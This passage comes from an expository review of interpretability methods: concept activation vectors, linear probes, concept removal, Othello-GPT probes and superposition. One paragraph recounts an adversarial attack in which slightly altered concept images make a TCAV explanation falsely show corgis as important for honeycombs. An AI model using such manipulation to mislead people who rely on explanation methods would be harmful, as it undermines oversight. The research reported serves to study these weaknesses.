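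This comparison favours the mean difference by design, because the mean difference estimates the average change within pairs if the concept is independent of everything else in the images. Tests of what the network does are more informative. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on artificial birds whose species depended on a single part, such as the wing. The networks had to use that part, so scores should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and a second network, the pattern-CAV gave the most extreme scores possible, while the classifiers' normals gave less extreme ones. In a third network, all the methods did equally well. But the measure ignored the sign, so a score of 0 counted as much as a score of 1.

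They also used the directions to reduce networks' reliance on the timestamp, by penalising sensitivity along them during further training. In VGG16, the share of the decision that another explanation method attributed to the timestamp fell from 62 to 26 per cent with the pattern-CAV, but only to between 54 and 60 per cent with the normals of various classifiers. In the other two networks, the pattern-CAV lowered this share by only two or three percentage points.

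Wenkmann and Garreau, by contrast, found that the methods gave very similar directions. Regularisation may explain some of the disagreement, because strong regularisation pulls the normal found by logistic regression towards the mean difference. The mean difference has become a common choice. *ConEx* (2026), which produces maps of where concepts influence a decision, uses it and still calls the result a CAV. But Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

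### Entangled concepts and conflicting layers

Neither method removes concepts that tend to occur with the chosen one. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example photographs of CEOs showed people in suits. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a problem for both CAVs and probes, since the score for one concept also includes the contributions of concepts that correlate with it.

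Nicolson and colleagues studied the problem with artificial images of coloured shapes. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and in another, only triangles were red. The networks had to recognise striped triangles of any colour. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. In the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues call the score for "red" misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not use colour. But a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise triangles of every other colour. Changing a shape's colour and measuring the change in the class score would show whether the network uses colour.

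Scores can also conflict between layers. For one class of these artificial images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers detected crosses in both layers with more than 93 per cent accuracy. But across many concepts and classes, an average of about 92 per cent of the layers with significant scores agreed on whether the influence was positive or negative, and the figure was similar for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

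### The choice of examples

All these results depend on a small collection of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different collections can lead to very different explanations of the same network. They also found that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

Nicolson and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a network that detects melanoma. They tried to learn directions for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, by comparing images that show the sign with random images of skin. The classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing. They then replaced the random images with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, and found that the choice of comparison images can greatly change what a CAV means. TCAV can compute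 a score even from a poor classifier, so users need to check the classifier's accuracy on new images before they interpret the score.

Someone can also manipulate the result by altering the examples. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed the pixels of the concept photographs by at most about 3 per cent of their range, without changing the network or the photographs of the class. This made corgis seem important for recognising honeycombs. They could also make stripes seem irrelevant to recognising zebras, even in networks with a different design from the one used to prepare the attack.

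Such weaknesses matter most in medicine, where a wrong explanation could make doctors trust a faulty diagnosis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that TCAV is highly sensitive to the quality, number and diversity of the example images, and reports that in pathology it is still mostly limited to research.

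## Linear probes of hidden layers

A concept activation vector is a linear probe put to another use. On their own, probes test the reading claim. The paper that introduced them as a general tool contains no sign that they descend from word embeddings, though they might seem to, since they treat a layer as a vector space and look for a direction in it.

### Thermometers for image classifiers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied how an image classifier makes its classes easier to tell apart from one layer to the next. They fitted a linear probe to each layer to predict the same classes as the network. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

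In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the sixteenth, rising only once. The later probes had the advantage of more input, because Alain and Bengio reduced each feature map to one number, which left 256 numbers per photograph in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six blocks that all gave the probes 1,024 numbers.

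In their tests on handwritten digits, a small network's random weights lowered the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent even before training, so a probe can do well on a layer that has learned nothing.

Alain and Bengio had two main reasons for using linear classifiers. First, the last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations just before it to be linearly separable, and a probe measures how close an earlier layer's activations are to being so. Second, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. They considered probes with several layers, but fitting those isn't a convex problem, and they thought it too early to use them.

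Neither reason requires concepts in general to be directions. Alain and Bengio mention that one could use labels other than the network's own classes, but they do not try it.

Their argument does not use word analogies, and they cite no work on word embeddings. They do cite *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which compared single units with random directions, but only for its adversarial examples. The closest precedent they name is a 2011 study by Montavon, Braun and Müller, which transformed the features of each layer and then fitted a linear classifier. They also discuss research on transfer, in which features from a network trained for one task are used for another. Researchers in that tradition use a simple classifier to measure how useful the features are, and have little interest in the direction of its weights.

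Brain researchers such as Haufe and colleagues were also fitting linear classifiers, but to recordings of brain activity. Alain and Bengio cite none of this work either. The two fields used nearly the same method, but there is no record here of one getting it from the other.

### Probes for grammar

Language researchers took up probes at about the same time. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) list two other 2016 papers, by Shi and colleagues and by Ettinger and colleagues, among the early studies that used linear functions as probes. Other early studies used small neural networks. Many of these studies tried to predict a sentence's linguistic properties from its sentence vector, a single list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. Word embeddings had made it common to represent language as vectors, but these probes tested the reading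 claim, not the comparison claim.

Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) looked for whole parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on "chase", so "dogs" and "cats" are two links apart. The probe is a single matrix B for all sentences, fitted so that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

is as close as possible to the number of links between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their activation vectors. To see why the distance is squared, suppose that every link corresponds to a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, words two links apart are then √2 apart, and the square of this distance is 2.

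Like the offset method, this probe uses the difference between two vectors. But after multiplying by B, it uses only the length of the difference, so it doesn't assign a direction to any grammatical concept. The probe is linear by design, because a flexible probe could learn to parse sentences by itself, given enough information about the words. A matrix can only do things like stretch the space or discard dimensions. If the probe succeeds, the distances between words in the tree are available in a simple form. We can't conclude that the network represents syntax linearly in general, because the method allows only linear probes.

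### Random labels as a control

Even a very accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang measured this risk with control tasks. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. "Dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurs, for example. The random labels say nothing about language, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

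selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear probe is almost as accurate on random labels. The linear probe memorises less, but still gets 71 per cent of the random labels right.

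Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word is easier to identify there.

Later papers disputed the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task memorises words, so the task doesn't resemble the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks ranked its own probe as the least selective, while its other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper's explanation is that activations contain the identity of the word, which helps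 a probe predict random labels, whereas control tasks attribute that success to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of memorisation then requires many bits, even if it is accurate.

Controls are most useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average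 of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe for nouns that memorises nothing could still rely on something that usually accompanies nouns, such as a preceding "the". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far when it says high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

### Removing a concept one direction at a time

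Word embeddings entered the history of probing in 2020, through work on removing concepts. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) began with the gender direction and with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that gender was still recoverable after its removal. Yoav Goldberg co-wrote both papers. The method in *Null It Out*, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes directions until linear classifiers can no longer predict the property.

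1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, and scale its normal w to length 1.
2. Remove each vector's component along w, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with the gender axis.
3. Train a new classifier on the resulting vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for 7,500 words with a strong male score, 7,500 with a strong female score and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4 per cent, whereas removing the offsets of the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used left it at 80.7 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude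 that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

This number is less informative than it seems, partly because Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the words by their dot product with a single vector, he − she. The property they removed was therefore by definition a function of one direction, and the other directions correlate with it.

The number also depends on the method of removal. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the mean difference was (2, 0) and the best classifier's normal pointed along (1, −0.8). INLP removes the normal first. This leaves the two class averages about 1.25 apart along the remaining direction, and a new classifier is still right 68 per cent of the time. A second round would remove that direction too, and so the whole plane. If we remove the mean difference instead, only the second coordinate is left. It has the same distribution in both classes, so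 accuracy falls to 50 per cent after one direction is removed.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this shortcut on word embeddings. A single projection based on class means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. Removing one direction can therefore be enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting a binary concept, even when INLP removes dozens. But neither number shows how many directions a network uses for the concept.

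### Taking grammar away from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing the property with INLP and checking whether the network's predictions got worse. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text from the words on both sides, and edited the 768-entry activation vectors in its last hidden layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results when BERT could also see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94 per cent of the time before any removal.

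| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
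| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The random control matters most in the first row. Removing 738 random directions does almost as much damage as removing grammatical relations, because both leave only 30 dimensions. The evidence is much stronger for broad parts of speech, where targeted removal lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points and random removal by about 4.

Phrase boundaries show most clearly why probe accuracy can mislead. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the property mattered for predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted,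 as in most of BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore make some small use of this information even in the last layer.

The removal itself may also be imperfect. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this with separate probes that played no part in the edits. They define completeness as how fully an edit changes its target, and selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, as how little it changes another property. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit must do well on both to score highly.

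They edited BERT's representation of grammatical number in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The edits targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and were meant to leave the number of "keys" unchanged. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers but moves the vector to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same measures.

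Turning a singular into a plural therefore worked better than erasing number. This may be because English has sentences with "boys" but none in which the subject has no number. Erasing number produces activation vectors unlike any that BERT or the probes encountered in training, so the low score for completeness may partly reflect the probes' errors on unfamiliar vectors. In either case, concluding from a failed removal that BERT doesn't use a property is risky.

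AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable only in BERT's last three layers. Edits based on non-linear probes did better in the first nine. Canby and colleagues warn that evidence for linear representations in the last layer may not apply to earlier ones, although they tested only one model and one grammatical property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to larger models, including one with eight billion parameters, mainly to compare a new editing method with older ones.

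### Black and white, mine and yours

A network that plays Othello shows how much the result of a probe can depend on the choice of concept. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own turns the enclosed discs over, and every move must turn over at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3, D3", without the rules or a board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time.

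Li and colleagues then probed Othello-GPT's activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were right 77 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 71 to 73 per cent for an untrained network. Non-linear probes reached 98 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes for these labels reached 91 per cent accuracy in the first layer and more than 99 per cent in later ones. In their own tests, linear probes for black and white scored only 62 to 75 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*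 (2023), a separate study, reports nearly the same accuracy for "mine" and "yours".

A simple example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the network stores a number m for a board square, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another number s, which is 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc is black if the product ms is 1. If m and s are plotted as coordinates, black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are opposite corners of a square, and white discs lie at the other two corners. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe for colour must fail on at least one corner, while a non-linear probe can compute the product.

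The scores for black and white are also less impressive than they look. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53 per cent of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 76 per cent. The results in both studies are close to that, so the linear probes may have learned little about colour.

Nanda and colleagues next tested whether the probes' directions could be used to change the model's predictions. They added the directions to the activations to turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit lowered the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction lowered it from 2.73 to 0.02. A vector that merely disturbed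 the model would be unlikely to do this well, because the predictions had to match a particular set of moves. Here, directions found by classifiers worked well for changing the model's predictions as well as for reading its activations, unlike in the smaller LLaMA-2 model that judged true and false statements.

The edits don't settle whether the linear description is right, because Li and colleagues' method, which follows the gradient of a non-linear probe, did almost as well at changing the owner of a disc, with 0.12 errors. The board directions also don't explain all of the model's predictions, because late in the game the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board.

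Nanda and colleagues credit the 2013 paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig with the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions in activation space. But that paper tested only word vectors, so the evidence about Othello is new. The Othello studies are more closely linked to work on image classifiers, with which they share authors. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both studies and the paper on concept activation vectors, and David Bau, who led *Network Dissection*, co-wrote the first Othello study.

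Nanda and colleagues may have found the network's own concept, or they may have redefined the concept until a linear probe succeeded. If there are no limits on redefinition, some definition will always make a probe succeed. For any direction w, we could define a concept as "all inputs for which w · x is positive", and a linear probe would detect it perfectly. New labels are therefore informative only if there is evidence for them besides the probe's accuracy.

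In this case, several pieces of evidence make it likely that "mine" and "yours" are closer than "black" and "white" to what the model uses. The new labels only swap black and white on every other move. This gives the probe information about whose turn it is, but not about which discs have changed colour during the game, which is the hard part. The labels also fit the rules, since the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Some of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier moves to later ones, attend only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's. The edits also changed the predicted moves as expected.

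This case is weaker support for the general expectation that concepts are directions. Black and white were reasonable concepts to look for, but the linear probes for them failed. Lee and colleagues take the case as evidence that the choice of feature decides whether a representation counts as linear. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model. Suppose a neuron in a network that calculates gravity stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second is arguably more natural, because Newton's law uses the square.

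If researchers can answer every failed probe by proposing another concept, no failure will count against the expectation. In a fairer test, they would choose the concept before fitting a probe. For example, they could train a new network on a version of Othello in which black and white capture discs by different rules. The legal moves would then depend on colour as well as on whose turn it is, so if the expectation is correct, linear probes for black and white should now succeed.

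## Superposition

The methods described so far look for one concept at a time, such as gender, stripes or the owner of a square on a board. A layer might have too few dimensions to give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. A space with d dimensions has at most d such directions, and a language model with a few thousand units per layer can write about many more people, places and ideas than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A feature is any property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a word for it.

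The idea grew out of research on ambiguous words and, separately, out of research on neurons in image classifiers that respond to unrelated things.

### Ambiguous words as sums

A word embedding has only one vector for "tie", although the word can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues, who had also proposed the theory of word vectors based on a drifting topic, studied such words in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (released in 2016, published in 2018). They proposed that an ambiguous word's vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word.

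Ordinary text does not mark which sense of a word is meant, so "Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" used artificial ambiguous words. It replaced every occurrence of two unrelated words with a single new word, then trained the embedding again. The new word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors.

We can see roughly why from word counts. Suppose again that the dot product of a word vector with a context vector approximates their PMI. Let word A be nine times as common as word B, and merge them into AB. If a context word is 100 times as likely as usual near B, and no more likely than usual near A, it is

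0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

times as likely near AB. The PMI is log 100 ≈ 4.6 for B and log 10.9 ≈ 2.4 for AB. The merged word therefore keeps about half of B's association with this context, although B accounts for only a tenth of its uses. If the context word belongs with A instead, AB keeps 98 per cent of the association. A sum of 0.98 times A's vector and 0.52 times B's would match both cases. But if the context word is only 10 times as likely as usual near B, AB keeps just 28 per cent. No fixed pair of weights fits every context, so the sum can only be approximate.

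Arora and colleagues then used sparse coding to break real word vectors into parts. This method looks for a set of vectors, called atoms, such that each word vector is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them. They recovered about 2,000 "atoms of discourse", each corresponding to a narrow topic. There were many more atoms than dimensions, since the word vectors had only a few hundred dimensions.

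Users of sparse coding choose how many atoms to look for, so the number 2,000 doesn't measure how many topics English has. The merged words are better evidence because the researchers knew in advance what the parts were. Elhage and colleagues call this work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

### Atoms in faces and captions

Gabriel Goh applied the idea to images in a 2016 blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector*. He started from White's smile vector, a direction that can add a smile to a face, and suggested that the whole latent vector might be a sum of such directions, with one for short hair, one for sunglasses and so on. He cited Arora and colleagues for evidence of this structure in word embeddings.

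Adding numbers usually loses information. If two numbers sum to 9, we can't tell whether they were 4 and 5 or 2 and 7. But if a vector is the sum of only a few vectors from a known list, we can often work out which ones, even if the list has many more vectors than each vector has entries. Compressed sensing is the mathematical study of when this is possible.

Goh applied sparse coding to the latent vectors of a variational autoencoder trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA. Unlike attribute vectors, this method did not require labeled photographs. He then looked at how each atom changed a face and found atoms for head angle, lighting, facial hair and expression. He could also use an atom to search the photographs for a feature, such as sunglasses.

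Goh did the same with NeuralTalk2, a network that writes captions for photographs. One photograph showed a keyboard and some Lego figures, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. The photograph's vector contained an atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, which suggests that the network had detected the figures even though the caption omitted them. Other atoms were harder to explain. One seemed to make captions count up to four, but it also turned "airplanes" into "knives", and Goh did not know why.

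This evidence consists of chosen examples. Sparse coding returns atoms for any set of vectors, and Goh named the atoms by looking at them, so Shalizi's warning about how easily people find themes also applies. Running the same procedure on vectors with shuffled entries would have shown how many atoms look meaningful by chance. Goh asked whether the structure came from the data or the design of the network, and whether sparse sums were the true form of the vectors or only an approximation.

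### Neurons with several meanings

Meanwhile, researchers who studied single neurons had found many that they could not describe with one concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate this neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle property that cats and cars share.

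Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves the term for neurons that respond to *unrelated* features. By this definition, the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in a human brain is a doubtful case. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts, but the two women acted in the same television series.

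Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

*Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks, which it describes as speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, where a direction is any linear combination of the neurons in a layer. The paper illustrates this claim with neurons that detect curves, neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, and a neuron that detects dogs' heads from any angle.

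The evidence for the curve detectors is thorough, and much stronger than a collection of images that seem to share a theme. Olah and colleagues generated images and collected photographs that activate the detectors, and also tested them on artificial curves. As they rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. They traced how the weights build the detectors out of simpler ones, and how later neurons use them to detect shapes such as circles. They also set the weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

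However, all three examples are single neurons. Each neuron's axis is a direction, so the examples are consistent with the claim that features correspond to directions, but they are equally consistent with the narrower claim that features correspond to neurons.

The best evidence for other combinations is a feature for cars. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The weights into the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, leaving no pure car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be explained by a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. They infer this from the weights. A direct test would be to add the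 car combination to the activations for a picture without a car and check whether later car features respond.

*Zoom In* cites the second word2vec paper but not the work on word senses or Goh's blog post, although Goh co-wrote *Zoom In*. Elhage and colleagues later brought the two lines of work together and cited both.

### A network small enough to check

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, which makes superposition hard to confirm there. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Olah was one of them, as was Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on concept activation vectors. Their basic model squeezes a list x of n feature values into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover x:

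h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The rows of Wᵀ are the columns of W, so multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction. The model then adds a constant from the bias b to each result and applies the ReLU.

A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of

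Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over all features and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, the model was trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions.

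Two features in one dimension are enough to show what the ReLU does. If W = [1, −1] and b = 0, then h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | (0.7, 0) |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.4 | (0, 0.4) |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The model recovers either feature perfectly if the other is zero, but fails if both are active. Without the ReLU, the outputs would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the total squared error would be x₁² + x₂², the same as for a model that always returns zeros.

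We can also calculate when this sharing reduces error. Suppose that both features are equally important and that each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The shared dimension causes errors only when both are active, and its expected squared error is p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average value for the other gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4, so sharing is better if p is below 4/7. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, sharing produces about a ninth as much error. In their experiments, Elhage and colleagues found abrupt changes between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own.

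### Five features in a pentagon

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.309) and the others are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.809). If the directions have length 1, there is no bias, and only one feature is active, at strength 1, its output is correctly 1, but its two neighbours also have outputs of 0.309. The ReLU removes only the negative outputs of the other two features.

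A negative bias can remove the rest. Let L be the squared length of each direction. To recover a feature at strength 1 exactly, we need

L + b = 1 and 0.309L + b = 0.

The solution is L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The longer directions fully offset the bias only at strength 1. At strength 0.5, the output is 1.447 × 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.276, and below strength 0.309 the output is zero. Training has to balance the errors at different strengths, so it may not arrive at exactly these numbers.

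Errors are larger when features are active together. Suppose the features are numbered in order around the pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, the model returns 1.447 for each. If features 1 and 3 are both at strength 1, it returns zero for both, and 0.447 for feature 2, which is absent. The pentagon is a good arrangement only because such combinations are rare. When each of the five features is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active in only about 2 per cent of cases.

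The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The model tended to use perpendicular directions, which don't interfere, for features that often occur together, and opposite directions for features that never do. A negative cosine similarity between two concept directions may therefore mean only that the concepts rarely occur together, not that they are opposites.

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can calculate with features in superposition. They trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to return the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature. As the features became sparser, more and more neurons responded to several, like the InceptionV1 neuron that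 responds to both cats and cars.

Researchers at Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results of the simpler models. The Redwood group also found that the conditions for superposition depend strongly on the activation function.

### What the toy model takes for granted

The toy model shows that a network can learn, through ordinary training, to store more features than it has dimensions. The model stores features as directions because its equation, h = Wx, allows no other way, so it does not show that real networks do the same.

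The model is also built to use the same direction to add a feature to h and to recover it. Garg and colleagues give a construction in which the direction that adds a feature and the direction that recovers it are almost at right angles. In a small, four-dimensional version, suppose the first feature adds (1, 0, 3, 0) to the activations and the second adds (0, 1, 3, 0). The probes (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3) recover them exactly, although the two features' directions are only 26 degrees apart and each probe is 84 degrees from the direction of the feature it recovers. Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements become impossible if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the recovery is nearly exact.

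The reasons to expect directions in real networks must therefore come from elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues cite word analogies, arithmetic with generated images and interpretable neurons, though they qualify the analogies with a "but see" citation. None of the three is direct evidence of overlapping directions in the hidden layers of language models.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also gives theoretical reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly. A neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, which naturally produces a linear feature. The next layer can pick out such a feature in one step, whereas a non-linear code would take several. Separate directions may also help a network apply what it has learned to new combinations of features. These are good reasons to think linear representations are convenient, but they don't rule out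 other kinds.

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe a non-linear way to store two numbers in one. The method rounds x down to one decimal place and puts y in the following decimal places. For example, x = 0.73 and y = 0.4 become 0.74, from which we can recover 0.7 and 0.4. Rounding creates sudden jumps, which networks can't compute exactly but can approximate with steep slopes. Even a rough version had a lower error than linear storage when both numbers were always active. Elhage and colleagues still think networks are unlikely to use such codes widely.

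"Toy Models of Superposition" treats superposition and polysemantic neurons as likely in real networks, but the pentagons and other shapes as much less certain. It points out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. The toy model predicts this pattern, but other differences between the layers could also cause it.

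Othello-GPT provided a riskier test. When linear probes for black and white pieces failed, Olah argued that the network might still be storing a different set of features linearly. Neel Nanda, who had the same idea independently, then found that the network linearly represented whether a piece was "mine" or "yours". In a comment published with the toy model paper, Nanda describes Olah's suggestion as an informal prediction made in advance. The suggestion contradicted the evidence at the time, but by Nanda's account Olah did not specify which features would be linear.

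*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* makes the more basic objection that directions can't describe how a network uses its non-linear functions. A ReLU network divides activation space into regions called polytopes, and within each region the later layers act as a single linear function. A vector that crosses into another region can have a different effect there, even if its direction stays the same. The paper therefore proposes these regions as the units of description. In the pentagon example, raising a feature from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't change the output, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.145. The direction still identifies the feature, but to predict the output we also need the strengths of that feature and the others.

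### How many features fit

It is surprisingly easy to find directions that are nearly at right angles. Take m vectors with d entries each, every entry being 1/√d or −1/√d at random. The probability that some pair has a cosine similarity larger than μ, positive or negative, is at most

m² exp(−dμ²/2).

If this is less than 1, a set without any such pair must exist. In 4,096 dimensions, there is room for at least 27,000 directions with a limit of 0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ with a limit of 0.2.

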